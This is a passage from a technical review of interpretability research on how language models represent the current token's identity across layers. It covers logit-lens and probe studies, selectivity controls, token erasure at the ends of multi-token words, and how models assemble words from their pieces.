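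The models also differ. BERT has twice as many layers, and its training included next-sentence prediction, which Brunner and colleagues think may have altered layer 12. On the "lyrical mix" sentence, the errors of BERT's own output layer grow from layer 10 onwards. BERT may therefore really lack the late recovery, but this evidence comes from only one sentence. Applying both methods to the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurements.

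### When causal models turn to the next token

Recent studies differ on where a causal model's hidden states shift from representing the current token to predicting the next one, with estimates ranging from the first layer to the last third of the network.

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, using the *logit lens*. This method applies a model's output layer to intermediate states to see which tokens rank highest. Over 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, they counted how often the input token and the next token were among the top five. The next token overtook the input token late in the model, at around layer 17. A similar change occurred at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

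The depth also varies from token to token. In a passage containing "musical chord into the intensities", the logit lens at "chord" returned the input word through layer 9, mostly "itself" from layers 11 to 17, and the correct next word, "into", from layer 18. At "musical", it returned the input word through layer 20.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found that hidden states shift sharply in the first layer, away from the input embeddings and toward the final states. They fitted one linear map from each layer's states to the input embeddings and another to the final states, then measured how far each map rotates vectors. A smaller rotation means the states are closer to that map's target.

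| GPT-2 large | Rotation to the input embeddings | Rotation to the final states |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.0° | 70.5° |
| After the first layer | 56.2° | 46.3° |

Chang and Bergen traced much of this turn to a small part of the network that predicts the next token from the current token alone, as a table of word-pair frequencies would. In the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to imitate such a table closely, and the largest share of these was in the first feed-forward block. When they removed these parameters from the full models, the models repeated a single frequent token.

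*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) helps reconcile the two findings. It compares the logit lens with a trained lens, which applies a learned linear map and a constant before the output layer, in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. After just one layer, the trained lens matched the model's final top prediction about 28% to 33% of the time. The logit lens matched it about 1% of the time in the early layers and reached 30% to 50% only in roughly the final fifth of the network. Much of the prediction is thus present early, but in directions that the output layer does not use. Studies that use fitted maps will therefore find an earlier turn toward the prediction than studies that use the logit lens.

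Neither turn marks where the current token's identity is lost. A map that predicts "the" after "of" must use the information that the current token is "of". If early predictions rely mainly on word pairs, as Chang and Bergen's results suggest, a probe for the next token and a probe for the current token may be using the same information.

### Active removal

Some neurons suppress the current token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of causal models with up to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of the network, they found feed-forward neurons that respond almost exclusively to a few tokens, usually variants of one word. The largest model has 5,351 of them. One responds to "school", "School" and "schools", and its output raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" while lowering the score of "school". More than 80%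 of these neurons suppress the tokens that activate them, so the network directly weakens the current token's signal as well as obscuring it with later additions.

However, a token can remain identifiable after its score is lowered. This neuron adds a vector in the same direction whenever "school" occurs and almost never otherwise, so the added vector marks the word. A probe might no longer be able to tell "school" from "schools" but still recognise that the token was one of the two.

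Any remaining trace of the current token also seems to do the model little harm. Lys and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and let one of them learn where to weaken its residual connections. Its accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points higher on four benchmarks. Weakening these connections also reduces everything else in the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the token's trace.

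### Keeping information for later positions

A causal model may also keep information because it is useful at later positions. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position only because it will be useful later. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, information that helps with the current prediction also happens to help with later ones.

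"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones, which were trained without the part of the signal that adjusts earlier positions to reduce later errors. On an artificial task that rewarded advance computation, the ordinary model had an error of 0.0074 and the myopic one 1.26, no better than always answering zero. On ordinary language, the difference was small for GPT-2 but grew with model size.

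*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third mechanism, *circuit sharing*. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns at one position also appears at others, whether or not it is useful there.

One of their tasks depends directly on token identity. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. To solve the task, the model has to record at each position in the first half whether the previous token was "A", although this does not help it predict the next token there, which is random. Two-layer models learned the task with ordinary training but not with myopic training.

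In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the prediction loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could recover parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well with or without it. The increase in loss is surprisingly large given the GPT-2 results of Wu, Morris and Levine, so it remains unclear how much language models depend on pre-caching.

Later positions can also read an earlier token from its lower-layer states, so the token doesn't have to stay prominent near the top for them to use it. Rofin and colleagues saw a comparable pattern in a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered the squares that affect the next legal move better than the squares that don't, and the gap widened with depth, but the probes still recovered the irrelevant squares better than chance.

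## Token identity by depth in recent language models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models and concluded that words become harder to identify with depth, but that large causal models lose less information about word identity than BERT does. One would expect causal models to lose more, because their last layers have to predict the next token. Rizwan and colleagues, in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that tokens are hardest to identify in the middle of the network and become easier again later. The two studies' detailed results agree more closely than these conclusions do.

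### Base forms in 25 models

Li and Subramani probed for a word's base form, or *lexeme*, rather than the exact token. The lexeme of both "walk" and "walked" is "walk". Their English texts contain 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 11,720 different word forms and 7,848 base forms. At each layer, they trained two probes on the hidden states at each word's last token.

The linear probe is a ridge regression. Let $H$ hold one training state per row, and let $Y$ have one column per base form, with a 1 for the right answer and zeros elsewhere. The probe's weights are

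$$W=(H^{\top}H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^{\top}Y,$$

where $\lambda=0.01$ discourages large weights. The probe multiplies a new state by $W$ and picks the column with the highest score. The other probe is an MLP with a hidden layer of 64 units.

The table gives the linear probe's accuracy in English for eight of the models, by relative depth.

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
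| BERT (smaller version) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

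Accuracy is lower at the end than at the start in every row. The causal models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters finish between 0.75 and 0.79, well above the two masked-style models in the top rows. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, changes these figures by at most six points.

The middle columns show two patterns. Accuracy falls at every step in BERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia. In all ten of the Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, it rises between 50% and 75% depth, and in nine of them it then falls again. Li and Subramani describe a steady decline because they averaged over groups that combined, for example, Llama 3.1 with Pythia. This averaging shrinks the rise to one to three percentage points.

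BERT's final score of 0.51 seems to conflict with the 93% that Brunner and colleagues found and the almost perfect recovery that Kugler and colleagues reported. The most likely reason is the small amount of training data. The English texts contain about seven occurrences of each base form on average, and Li and Subramani set some of these aside for testing. Kugler and colleagues' probe also did badly when they trained it on 0.1% of their data.

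The table is weak evidence that masked models lose more token identity than causal ones. Llama 3.1's vectors have 4,096 numbers and BERT's have 768, so a linear probe has more features to use in Llama. The smallest GPT-2, whose vectors also have 768 numbers, scores 0.53 at its last layer, close to BERT's score. DeBERTa-v3 is a special case because it is trained only to classify each token as original or replaced, so its last layer doesn't have to identify the token.

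The paper's text reports that Turkish has the largest drop of any language, from 0.95 to 0.25. Its table doesn't support these figures for the linear probe, which ends between 0.61 and 0.80 in the six models tested. The low scores come from the MLP, which ends between 0.23 and 0.44.

### A dip at mid-depth

Rizwan and colleagues probed for the exact token at every position. Their probe applies a learned matrix $W_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$ to the hidden state $h$, then compares the result by angle with every row $e_v$ of the model's input embedding table:

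$$s_v=\frac{(W_\ell h+b_\ell)\cdot e_v}{\lVert W_\ell h+b_\ell\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}.$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the right token. $W_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix, which is equivalent to the untrained cosine lookup, and a weak penalty limits how far it moves from there. The training text was about 3,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. The models were Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two *embedding models*, which were trained further to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

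Accuracy was lowest across roughly the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the output. The Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models that Li and Subramani tested show much the same pattern in English.

Rizwan and colleagues found that performance also dropped at mid-depth when they averaged a sentence's hidden states and used the result to classify, retrieve or compare texts. A linear probe for word senses, which has to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank, showed a similar dip in Gemma 3 12B. They therefore found no exchange of a word's identity for its meaning in the middle layers, which seem to be harder to read by simple methods in general.

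*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one exception. They gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words, then trained a probe to recognise the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it in the other. In the middle layers, the pattern became easier to read while the visible token became harder to read. However, they probed the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream, not the hidden state. A layer may add nothing about a token while leaving an earlier copy of it intact, so a low probe score on that vector doesn't show that the hidden state has lost the token.

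### Why one study reports a decline and the other a dip

The two studies use different labels. Li and Subramani's probe predicts a word's base form, so confusing "dog" with "dogs" counts as correct, while Rizwan and colleagues count it as an error. The base-form probe also has to identify a whole word from its last token, even when the tokeniser has split it. In Russian, the probe's accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B starts at 0.32 and reaches 0.96 a quarter of the way through the model, presumably because attention has by then brought in information from the word's earlier tokens. Neither difference explains why accuracy recovers late in some models and not in others.

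The choice of models explains more. Rizwan and colleagues tested only recent models, and in the other study only the recent large models recover. Those that recover were all trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, and the rest on 1 trillion or fewer. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia 6.9B declines steadily while OLMo 2 7B, which is only slightly larger, recovers. The two groups also differ in design, so this comparison can't establish that training data is the cause.

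Whether a network shows the dip can also depend on the language. Qwen2.5 7B shows it in English, but in Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish its accuracy falls steadily after the first quarter.

Accuracy also depends on the type of probe. Halfway through Qwen2.5 1.5B, the linear probe identifies 61% of base forms and the MLP identifies 90%. With the MLP, that model's accuracy falls from 96% at a quarter depth to 73% at the end, with no dip in between. The dip also disappears in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but remains in Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy rises from 73% to 81%. So in several models, the words the linear probe misses at mid-depth are still encoded in the hidden states, in a form it cannot use.

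Compression does not seem to explain the dip in every model. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few entries of the hidden states become so large that a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance. Pythia nevertheless shows no dip, while OLMo 2 has one without this compression. Rizwan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using *prompt entropy*, which measures how evenly the vectors of one text spread over different directions. In most of their models the dip came near the lowest entropy, but it also appeared in a model with bidirectional attention, where entropy stayed roughly constant.

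### What near-zero selectivity means

A probe with enough parameters can memorise which vectors go with which labels, so high accuracy might reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in 2019, the *control task*. It gives every word form a random label, which the form keeps wherever it occurs, and trains an identical probe on these labels. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

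$$\mathrm{Sel}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

For base forms, Li and Subramani found selectivity close to zero in most settings, and at most about 0.18 for the linear probe in English. They concluded that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations rather than lexical structure. This conclusion is reasonable for base forms, but it does not imply that the states fail to identify the word.

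Suppose the control task labels "walk" 3, "walked" 7, "dog" 1 and "dogs" 4. These labels are arbitrary, so the only way to get them right in a new sentence is to recognise the word form. A hidden state that identifies the form perfectly therefore allows perfect scores on both tasks, and selectivity is zero.

| What the probe can read from the state | Base-form accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
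|---|---|---|---|
| The exact word form | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The base form but not the ending | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Nothing about the word | about 0% | about 0% | about 0 |

Control accuracy, unlike selectivity alone, can distinguish the first row from the last. It equals base-form accuracy minus selectivity. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, base-form accuracy is 0.75 and selectivity is 0.12, so the control probe was right 63% of the time. If there were about as many random labels as base forms, chance accuracy would be near zero, and the control probe's success would be direct evidence that word forms can still be identified from the last layer.

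At the input of the same model (depth 0), selectivity is −0.003, even though base-form accuracy is 0.86 and no contextual mixing has yet blurred the token's identity.

Chinese provides a natural experiment because its words hardly inflect. The Chinese texts contain 11,237 word forms and 11,184 base forms, so the control is almost the same task with the labels renamed. The two tasks differ more in languages with more forms per base form, which should give selectivity more room to rise.

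| Language | Word forms per base form | Highest selectivity, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 0.22 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.14 |

The figures roughly match this expectation, except for Turkish. The highest Turkish value comes from a small model trained only on Turkish, while the four Qwen2.5 models stay near zero. For Chinese, accuracy ranges from 0.67 to 0.98, but selectivity stays at zero.

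Li and Subramani contrast these low values with selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for *inflection*, meaning features such as plural or past tense. Much of that contrast comes from the number of labels. English has only eight inflection labels in these data, so a linear probe on BERT's vectors has $768\times8=6{,}144$ weights. That is too few to store an arbitrary label for each of 11,720 word forms, so the control fails. The base-form probe has 768 weights for each of thousands of labels. Consistent with this explanation, inflection selectivity at depth 0 is 0.35 in BERT but only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, where longer vectors let the control succeed.

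This kind of control is useless for a probe of exact token identity. Giving each vocabulary entry a random label only renames the entries, so a classifier will do equally well on both versions and selectivity will be zero. It is more informative to compare the probe with one that sees only the earlier words, since some tokens are easy to guess from context and a hidden state contains that context. Accuracy on tokens that never occurred in the probe's training data is also more informative.

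### Classifying words or matching embeddings

The last of these tests is impossible with an ordinary classifier. In the ridge regression above, a base form that is missing from the training data has a column of zeros in $Y$ and so a column of zeros in $W$. Its score is zero for every state, so it will almost never be predicted.

The problem also affects rare words, but less severely. Li and Subramani found that accuracy was high for frequent words and that most errors were on rare ones. Depth probably makes this worse. In the first layers, all occurrences of a word have nearly the same vector, so a probe can learn the word from one or two examples. In later layers, the vectors vary with context, and the probe needs more examples to find what they have in common. With a fixed set of training texts, accuracy would therefore fall with depth even if a probe with unlimited data could read every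 layer equally well. This effect probably explains some of the decline in the first table.

A probe that maps states into the embedding space, like the regression of Brunner and colleagues, avoids the problem of missing columns. Brunner and colleagues trained their map only to bring its output close to the right embedding. Rizwan and colleagues also map into the embedding space, but they train with a softmax over the whole vocabulary, including "dogs" and "puppy", which also pushes the probe's output away from the wrong embeddings.

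A matrix from states to embeddings is also a much smaller probe than a classifier over the same vocabulary. For gpt-oss, the matrix needs 8.3 million weights, while a classifier would need 579 million (2,880 × 201,088). The matrix cannot memorise tokens one at a time, so a high score is stronger evidence about the model.

The price is less freedom to adapt. Before the division by lengths, the score for token $v$ is

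$$(Wh+b)\cdot e_v=h\cdot(W^{\top}e_v)+b\cdot e_v,$$

so the probe reads every token along a direction that the same matrix $W^{\top}$ produces from its embedding. A classifier can choose each direction independently. If a middle layer encodes tokens in a way that no single matrix can line up with the embedding table, this probe will do badly even though a classifier with enough data might succeed. Its accuracy is a lower limit on what a linear probe could read.

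Average accuracy over running text also depends heavily on common tokens such as "the" and the comma. Rizwan and colleagues shuffled documents to make the training passages more varied, but shuffling doesn't change how often these tokens occur. They reported no control task and no separate accuracy for unseen tokens, which would show how much of the dip comes from rare words.

It is also hard to tell which probe has more capacity. The MLP compresses each state to 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of base forms, and for BERT's vectors it has about a tenth as many weights as the linear probe. Li and Subramani nevertheless treat the MLP as the more powerful probe, and take its lower selectivity as a sign that extra capacity captures spurious correlations. The bottleneck may be why the MLP does worse than the linear probe in the last layer of many causal models, with 0.57 against 0.75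 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest GPT-2 it scores 0.08 against 0.53, a gap large enough to suggest that training failed. The MLP's high scores are still good evidence that the information is present, but its low scores are only weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Attention outputs and the residual stream

Li and Subramani also trained probes on attention's output before the network adds it to the residual stream. In middle layers, these probes identified the base form only about 20% to 40% of the time, compared with 60% to 90% for probes on the residual stream. This is the comparison needed to test the account of quiet directions, and it supports the idea that the residual connection carries the token's identity past the attention blocks while attention mostly adds other information.

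It does not show that the two occupy separate directions, since a strong copy of the token could survive in directions that attention also uses. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the method averaged the attention outputs over all heads in a layer, which may discard information that the heads contain separately.

### The fall near the output

Both studies find lower accuracy at the end of the network than shortly before it. A natural explanation is that the network has to predict the next token. Kim (2026) tested this explanation in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* by giving prediction its own set of layers.

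Kim trained models in which one stack of layers builds the states that other positions read, and a second stack, with separate weights, makes the prediction. Kim then used linear probes to recover the *previous* token from each layer. In the ordinary 12-layer transformer, the probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, which means the typical probability it gave the right token fell from about 12% to 2%. In one of the two-stack models, the loss was 2.03 at the last of the first stack's 12 layers, while in the second stack it rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12.

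The previous token therefore became hard to recover where the vector had to turn into a prediction, rather than through depth alone. Kim did not probe for the current token, which has a direct route through the residual connection, so the result applies to the current token only by analogy. The current token's score also falls less steeply in the larger models, from 0.82 to 0.75 over the last quarter of Llama 3.1 8B.

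The logit lens is a poor guide to whether a hidden state still encodes the current word, as two studies of Gemma 2 2B together show. When Lys and colleagues applied the lens to the model's middle layers, it often returned unrelated strings such as "AddTagHelper" instead of the input token or the next one. Li and Subramani's linear probe, however, identified 69% of base forms halfway through the model and 79% three quarters of the way through, which is after the layer where the next token starts to rank above the input token in the lens's output.

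### Changes during pretraining

Training makes a word's identity harder to recover from hidden states. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B from different stages of pretraining, starting after a single step for Pythia. Accuracy at recovering a word's base form was highest in the early checkpoints and tended to fall as training went on. Since the nearly untrained network scored so well, its accuracy must come mostly from the architecture. Further training overwrites some of the information about the word's identity, as expected from the training objective.

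Over the same period, accuracy fell but selectivity rose, so control accuracy must have fallen faster, which means that the exact word form lost readability faster than the base form did. Inflection was already easy to read in the earliest copies and stayed so.

Models that perform better also seem to devote less of their representation to the current token. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) compared 47 models by the proportion

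$$\phi=\frac{I(Z;x_t)}{\mathcal{H}(Z)},$$

where $I(Z;x_t)$ is the information that the representation $Z$ contains about the current token and $\mathcal{H}(Z)$ is the representation's total entropy. A smaller proportion for the token, and a larger one for the words just before it, went with better performance. This is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways. It is also compatible with the high probe accuracy of large models, because $\phi$ is a share and not an amount. A model with 10 bits about the token out of 20 has a share of 50%, and one with the same 10 bits out of 40 has a share of 25%, yet both contain equally much about the token.

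## When word pieces merge and the token is lost

The tokeniser of Llama-2-7b, a 32-layer causal model, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", and two look like unrelated words. The model has to combine all four to get the meaning, and it can finish only at the last piece because a causal model can't use later tokens. At such positions, the token's identity becomes unreadable much more abruptly than in the general decline with depth.

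### Probes at the ends of names and words

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At every layer, separate probes predicted the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

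Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2 and 5,495 for Llama-3, so the model had to know the subject. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for "Star" and for "Wars" itself. The team had expected the state at that token to store the earlier tokens too. According to their project page, the loss occurs at around layer 10. Accuracy didn't drop this way for tokens outside the subject, and it dropped only mildly, if at all, for a subject's first and middle tokens. The team named the effect *token erasure*.

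Erasure depends on the subject having several tokens. When the subject was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it nearly 100% of the time. In both models, the last tokens of multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles showed the same drop in probe accuracy as the CounterFact subjects.

The probes may have been trained on too few word pieces. The training sample contains only about 13 tokens per vocabulary entry for Llama-2 and about three for Llama-3. Feucht and colleagues reply that first and middle pieces would then suffer as much as last ones. They also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the training sample. The median was zero for both subjects and non-subjects, and the effect remained after they removed the few non-subject sequences that were common, so a simple imbalance in the training sample is an unlikely explanation. But the probes may still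 have been trained on too few word endings to learn how a layer-10 state encodes the last piece of a word.

### Finding words by what disappears

If erasure marks the end of a unit, it can be used to find the units. Feucht and colleagues define $\delta(t,i)$ as the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probes at position $t$ give to the correct token $i$ places away. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the *erasure score* is

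$$\psi_{p,q}=\frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0)+\sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1}s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big),$$

where $s(t,i)$ is 1 if the token at $t+i$ belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. Erasure inside the sequence raises the score, and erasure that reaches back past its start lowers it.

In the phrase "go to Calgary", "Calgary" is split into "Cal", "g" and "ary". In this example, which uses invented numbers, every drop that counts within the word is 0.8, and the probabilities for "go" and "to" do not change.

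| Candidate sequence | Drops inside | Drops reaching back past the start | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, ary | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Cal, g, ary | 3.2 | 0 | 0.46 |
| to, Cal, g, ary | 3.2 | 0 | 0.36 |

The whole word scores highest. The shorter candidate scores lower because "Cal" also disappears from the states at "g" and "ary", and the longer one scores lower because its score is the same drops divided by a larger number.

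The algorithm segments a document by first scoring every possible sequence. It then accepts sequences from highest score to lowest, skipping any that overlap with one already accepted, until it has covered the text. In a Wikipedia passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.58, "twists" 0.56 and "low bass" 0.41, while ", and fast whole" scored 0.02.

The highest scores reflect more than erasure, because the score also rises with a clear boundary at the start of a word. For a two-token sequence, the score averages two terms for drops in readability inside the sequence and three for the tokens before it. Complete erasure can therefore contribute at most 2/5, or 0.4. Yet "storm", listed as two tokens, scored 0.72 on text from the Pile. By the formula, at least 0.32 of that must come from preceding tokens that became *easier* to read between layers 1 and 9.

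Feucht and colleagues then collected the multi-token sequences that the algorithm found more than once in 500 Wikipedia articles. Llama-2 yielded 1,808 sequences, of which 44.9% were real multi-token words or named entities. But the list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles and 1.6% of the entities. On the Pile, 29.7% of Llama-2's sequences were words or entities. For Llama-3, only 3% to 5% were.

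The team points out that Llama-3's vocabulary is four times as large, so more words are already single tokens and longer phrases such as "gold medalists" take their place in its list. That explains part of the difference, but the list also contains fragments such as "an unincorpor" and "Elisio de Med". There is no reference list of the units a model treats as words, so it is hard to tell errors from discoveries. The probe results are good evidence that erasure happens at the ends of words, but the score identifies few of those words.

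### How the pieces become a word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the assembled word instead of the missing piece. They first showed that Llama-2-7b's states differ between real and made-up words. They made up words by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real ones, keeping prefixes and suffixes in plausible places. A classifier using a state's four nearest neighbours distinguished the two with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Its accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last piece of longer words, so the difference appears mainly once the word is complete.

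Next, they split words that are normally single tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with all the model's input embeddings. At layer 15, the nearest embedding was that of the original whole word more than 80% of the time. An untrained lookup at "ts" therefore usually finds "cats", a token that was never in the input.

Words with no vocabulary entry need another test. Kaplan and colleagues used a new prompt to have the model repeat a word, with the hidden state of the word's last piece in place of the usual input embedding. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the original pieces in the right order 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked.

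Attention to the earlier pieces is strong in the first two or three layers and then drops by up to 90%. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of this step in GPT-2's weights without running the model on any text. They calculated which earlier tokens each first-layer head would favour for a given current token, using only the identities of the two tokens. One head most favours "Liber" before "tarian" and "sap" before "iens". Other terms in the same calculation favour nearby positions, whatever the tokens are.

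The feed-forward blocks then produce a vector for the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word's embedding, about 5% of the layers' outputs, the lookup's success fell from 85% to 18%. Part of this drop was inevitable, since they removed the vectors that the lookup detects. Their test with capital cities is stronger evidence. With country names split in two, the model named the capital 88% of the time. Removing random feed-forward outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%.

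In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the two steps more cleanly by copying vectors from one run of the model to another. They paired splits that share a last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The model builds "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. Copying the second layer's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the late state at "or" towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to a successful run. In pairs that share the first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention thus delivers information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one.

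The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Models with rotary position embeddings needed one to five layers, and those with learned position embeddings needed five to ten. For words of more than two pieces, the middle positions help pass along information about the first piece.

Busigin and Pinter dispute Kaplan and colleagues' description of the feed-forward step as retrieving a word from an "inner lexicon". They multiplied the second layer's feed-forward output by different factors and found that the state's similarity to the whole word changed smoothly, with no threshold, which they take to rule out a discrete lookup. But the test does not settle the matter, because scaling a stored vector after the block retrieved it could change the similarity just as smoothly. Their method also covers only artificially split words, because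 it needs a single-token version of each word for comparison.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared words that naturally span several tokens with single-token words, using vectors from two models to predict how closely related people judge pairs of words to be. The input embeddings gave rank correlations of only 0.15 and 0.06 for multi-token pairs, against 0.63 and 0.62 for single-token pairs. Using the hidden states at each word's last token, around layers 5 and 6, raised the multi-token correlations to 0.59 and 0.51 but barely changed the single-token ones.

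Models can assemble words even from single letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters. They counted a usual token as recovered if it was among the five nearest vocabulary entries for any state in a layer. At the best layer, the share of tokens recovered was about 96% for Gemma 2 9B, 51% to 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and 56% to 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. A match at any position counts, which makes the measure generous, but the team reports the same pattern when only a token's own characters count. Removing the recovered tokens' directions from the early layers onwards made the models' answers much worse, while removing them only in late layers had little effect.

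### Discarded or re-encoded

In these models, the whole word becomes readable in roughly the same layers where its last piece becomes unreadable. The model may discard the piece once it has represented the word, or it may re-encode the piece in a form that a linear probe trained on ordinary text misses. Feucht and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, suggesting that the model may overwrite the tokens "Star" and "Wars" as it forms the concept of *Star Wars*. For causal models, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different inputs still produce different states, so the information is not completely lost. The question is whether the piece remains in a form that some practical method could read.

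The repetition test favours re-encoding for familiar words. If the model can write out every piece of a word from a state, that state must contain enough information to determine the pieces. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found the same for names. They gave a model only the hidden state from a name's last token and one trained vector that served as an instruction to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, although 13% of the test names were single tokens and so easier. When they retrained the instruction vector for random three-token sequences, the best model reproduced only 9%.

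Linear probes show the opposite pattern. They recover earlier tokens better at ordinary positions than at the ends of names, while regeneration works much better for names than for arbitrary sequences. The two results come from different models and are scored differently, with regeneration counted as correct only if all three tokens are right. Still, the contrast is easiest to explain if the end of a name encodes its pieces in another form.

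The model itself can use that form. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads that read the last token of a multi-token word and raise the probability of the word's second piece when the model copies it. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) used such heads to extract two parts of a word's last-token state. One part worked better on tasks about meaning, such as matching countries to capitals, and the other on changes of form, such as turning "quick" into "quickly". Some information about the surface form therefore survives separately from the meaning.

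But a model can also work out the pieces from the word. If a state contains only "northeastern", the model can still write "astern" as the last piece because it has learned how the word is spelled. The state would then no longer store the piece separately, though anyone who knew the word and the tokeniser could deduce it.

For rare names, even this route often fails. Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency in training text mattered more than its length. One model, Phi-2, produced the full name 64% of the time from the last state alone, and 93% of the time when it could also copy from the surrounding text. Some errors kept the meaning but not the form, such as "Yangon" for "Rangoon", two names for the same city. Others kept only the type of name, such as "Lee Dong-kook" for "Kim Pan Keun", both Korean names. The team could construct artificial vectors from which the model wrote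 out almost any name, so the failures are not due to a lack of space. They also do not prove that the information is missing, because one trained instruction vector is a limited way to read it out.

An experimenter could separate the readings by keeping each word the same and changing how it is split into pieces. For example, "advanced" could be split as "ad" + "vanced" in some texts and "advance" + "d" in others. After doing the same for thousands of words, the experimenter would train new probes to identify the last piece from layer-10 states. The probes should be trained and tested only on the ends of words, and the test words should not appear in the training data, so that the probes cannot memorise how each word is spelled.

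If a linear probe succeeded, the model would have kept the piece in directions that the original probes did not use. If only a non-linear probe succeeded, the piece would survive in a less accessible form. If both failed while the whole word remained easy to identify, the model would have discarded the piece for practical purposes. Made-up words would also be a useful test, since they have no learned spelling from which to deduce the pieces. The code for *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* already includes the original probes and scripts for training new ones.

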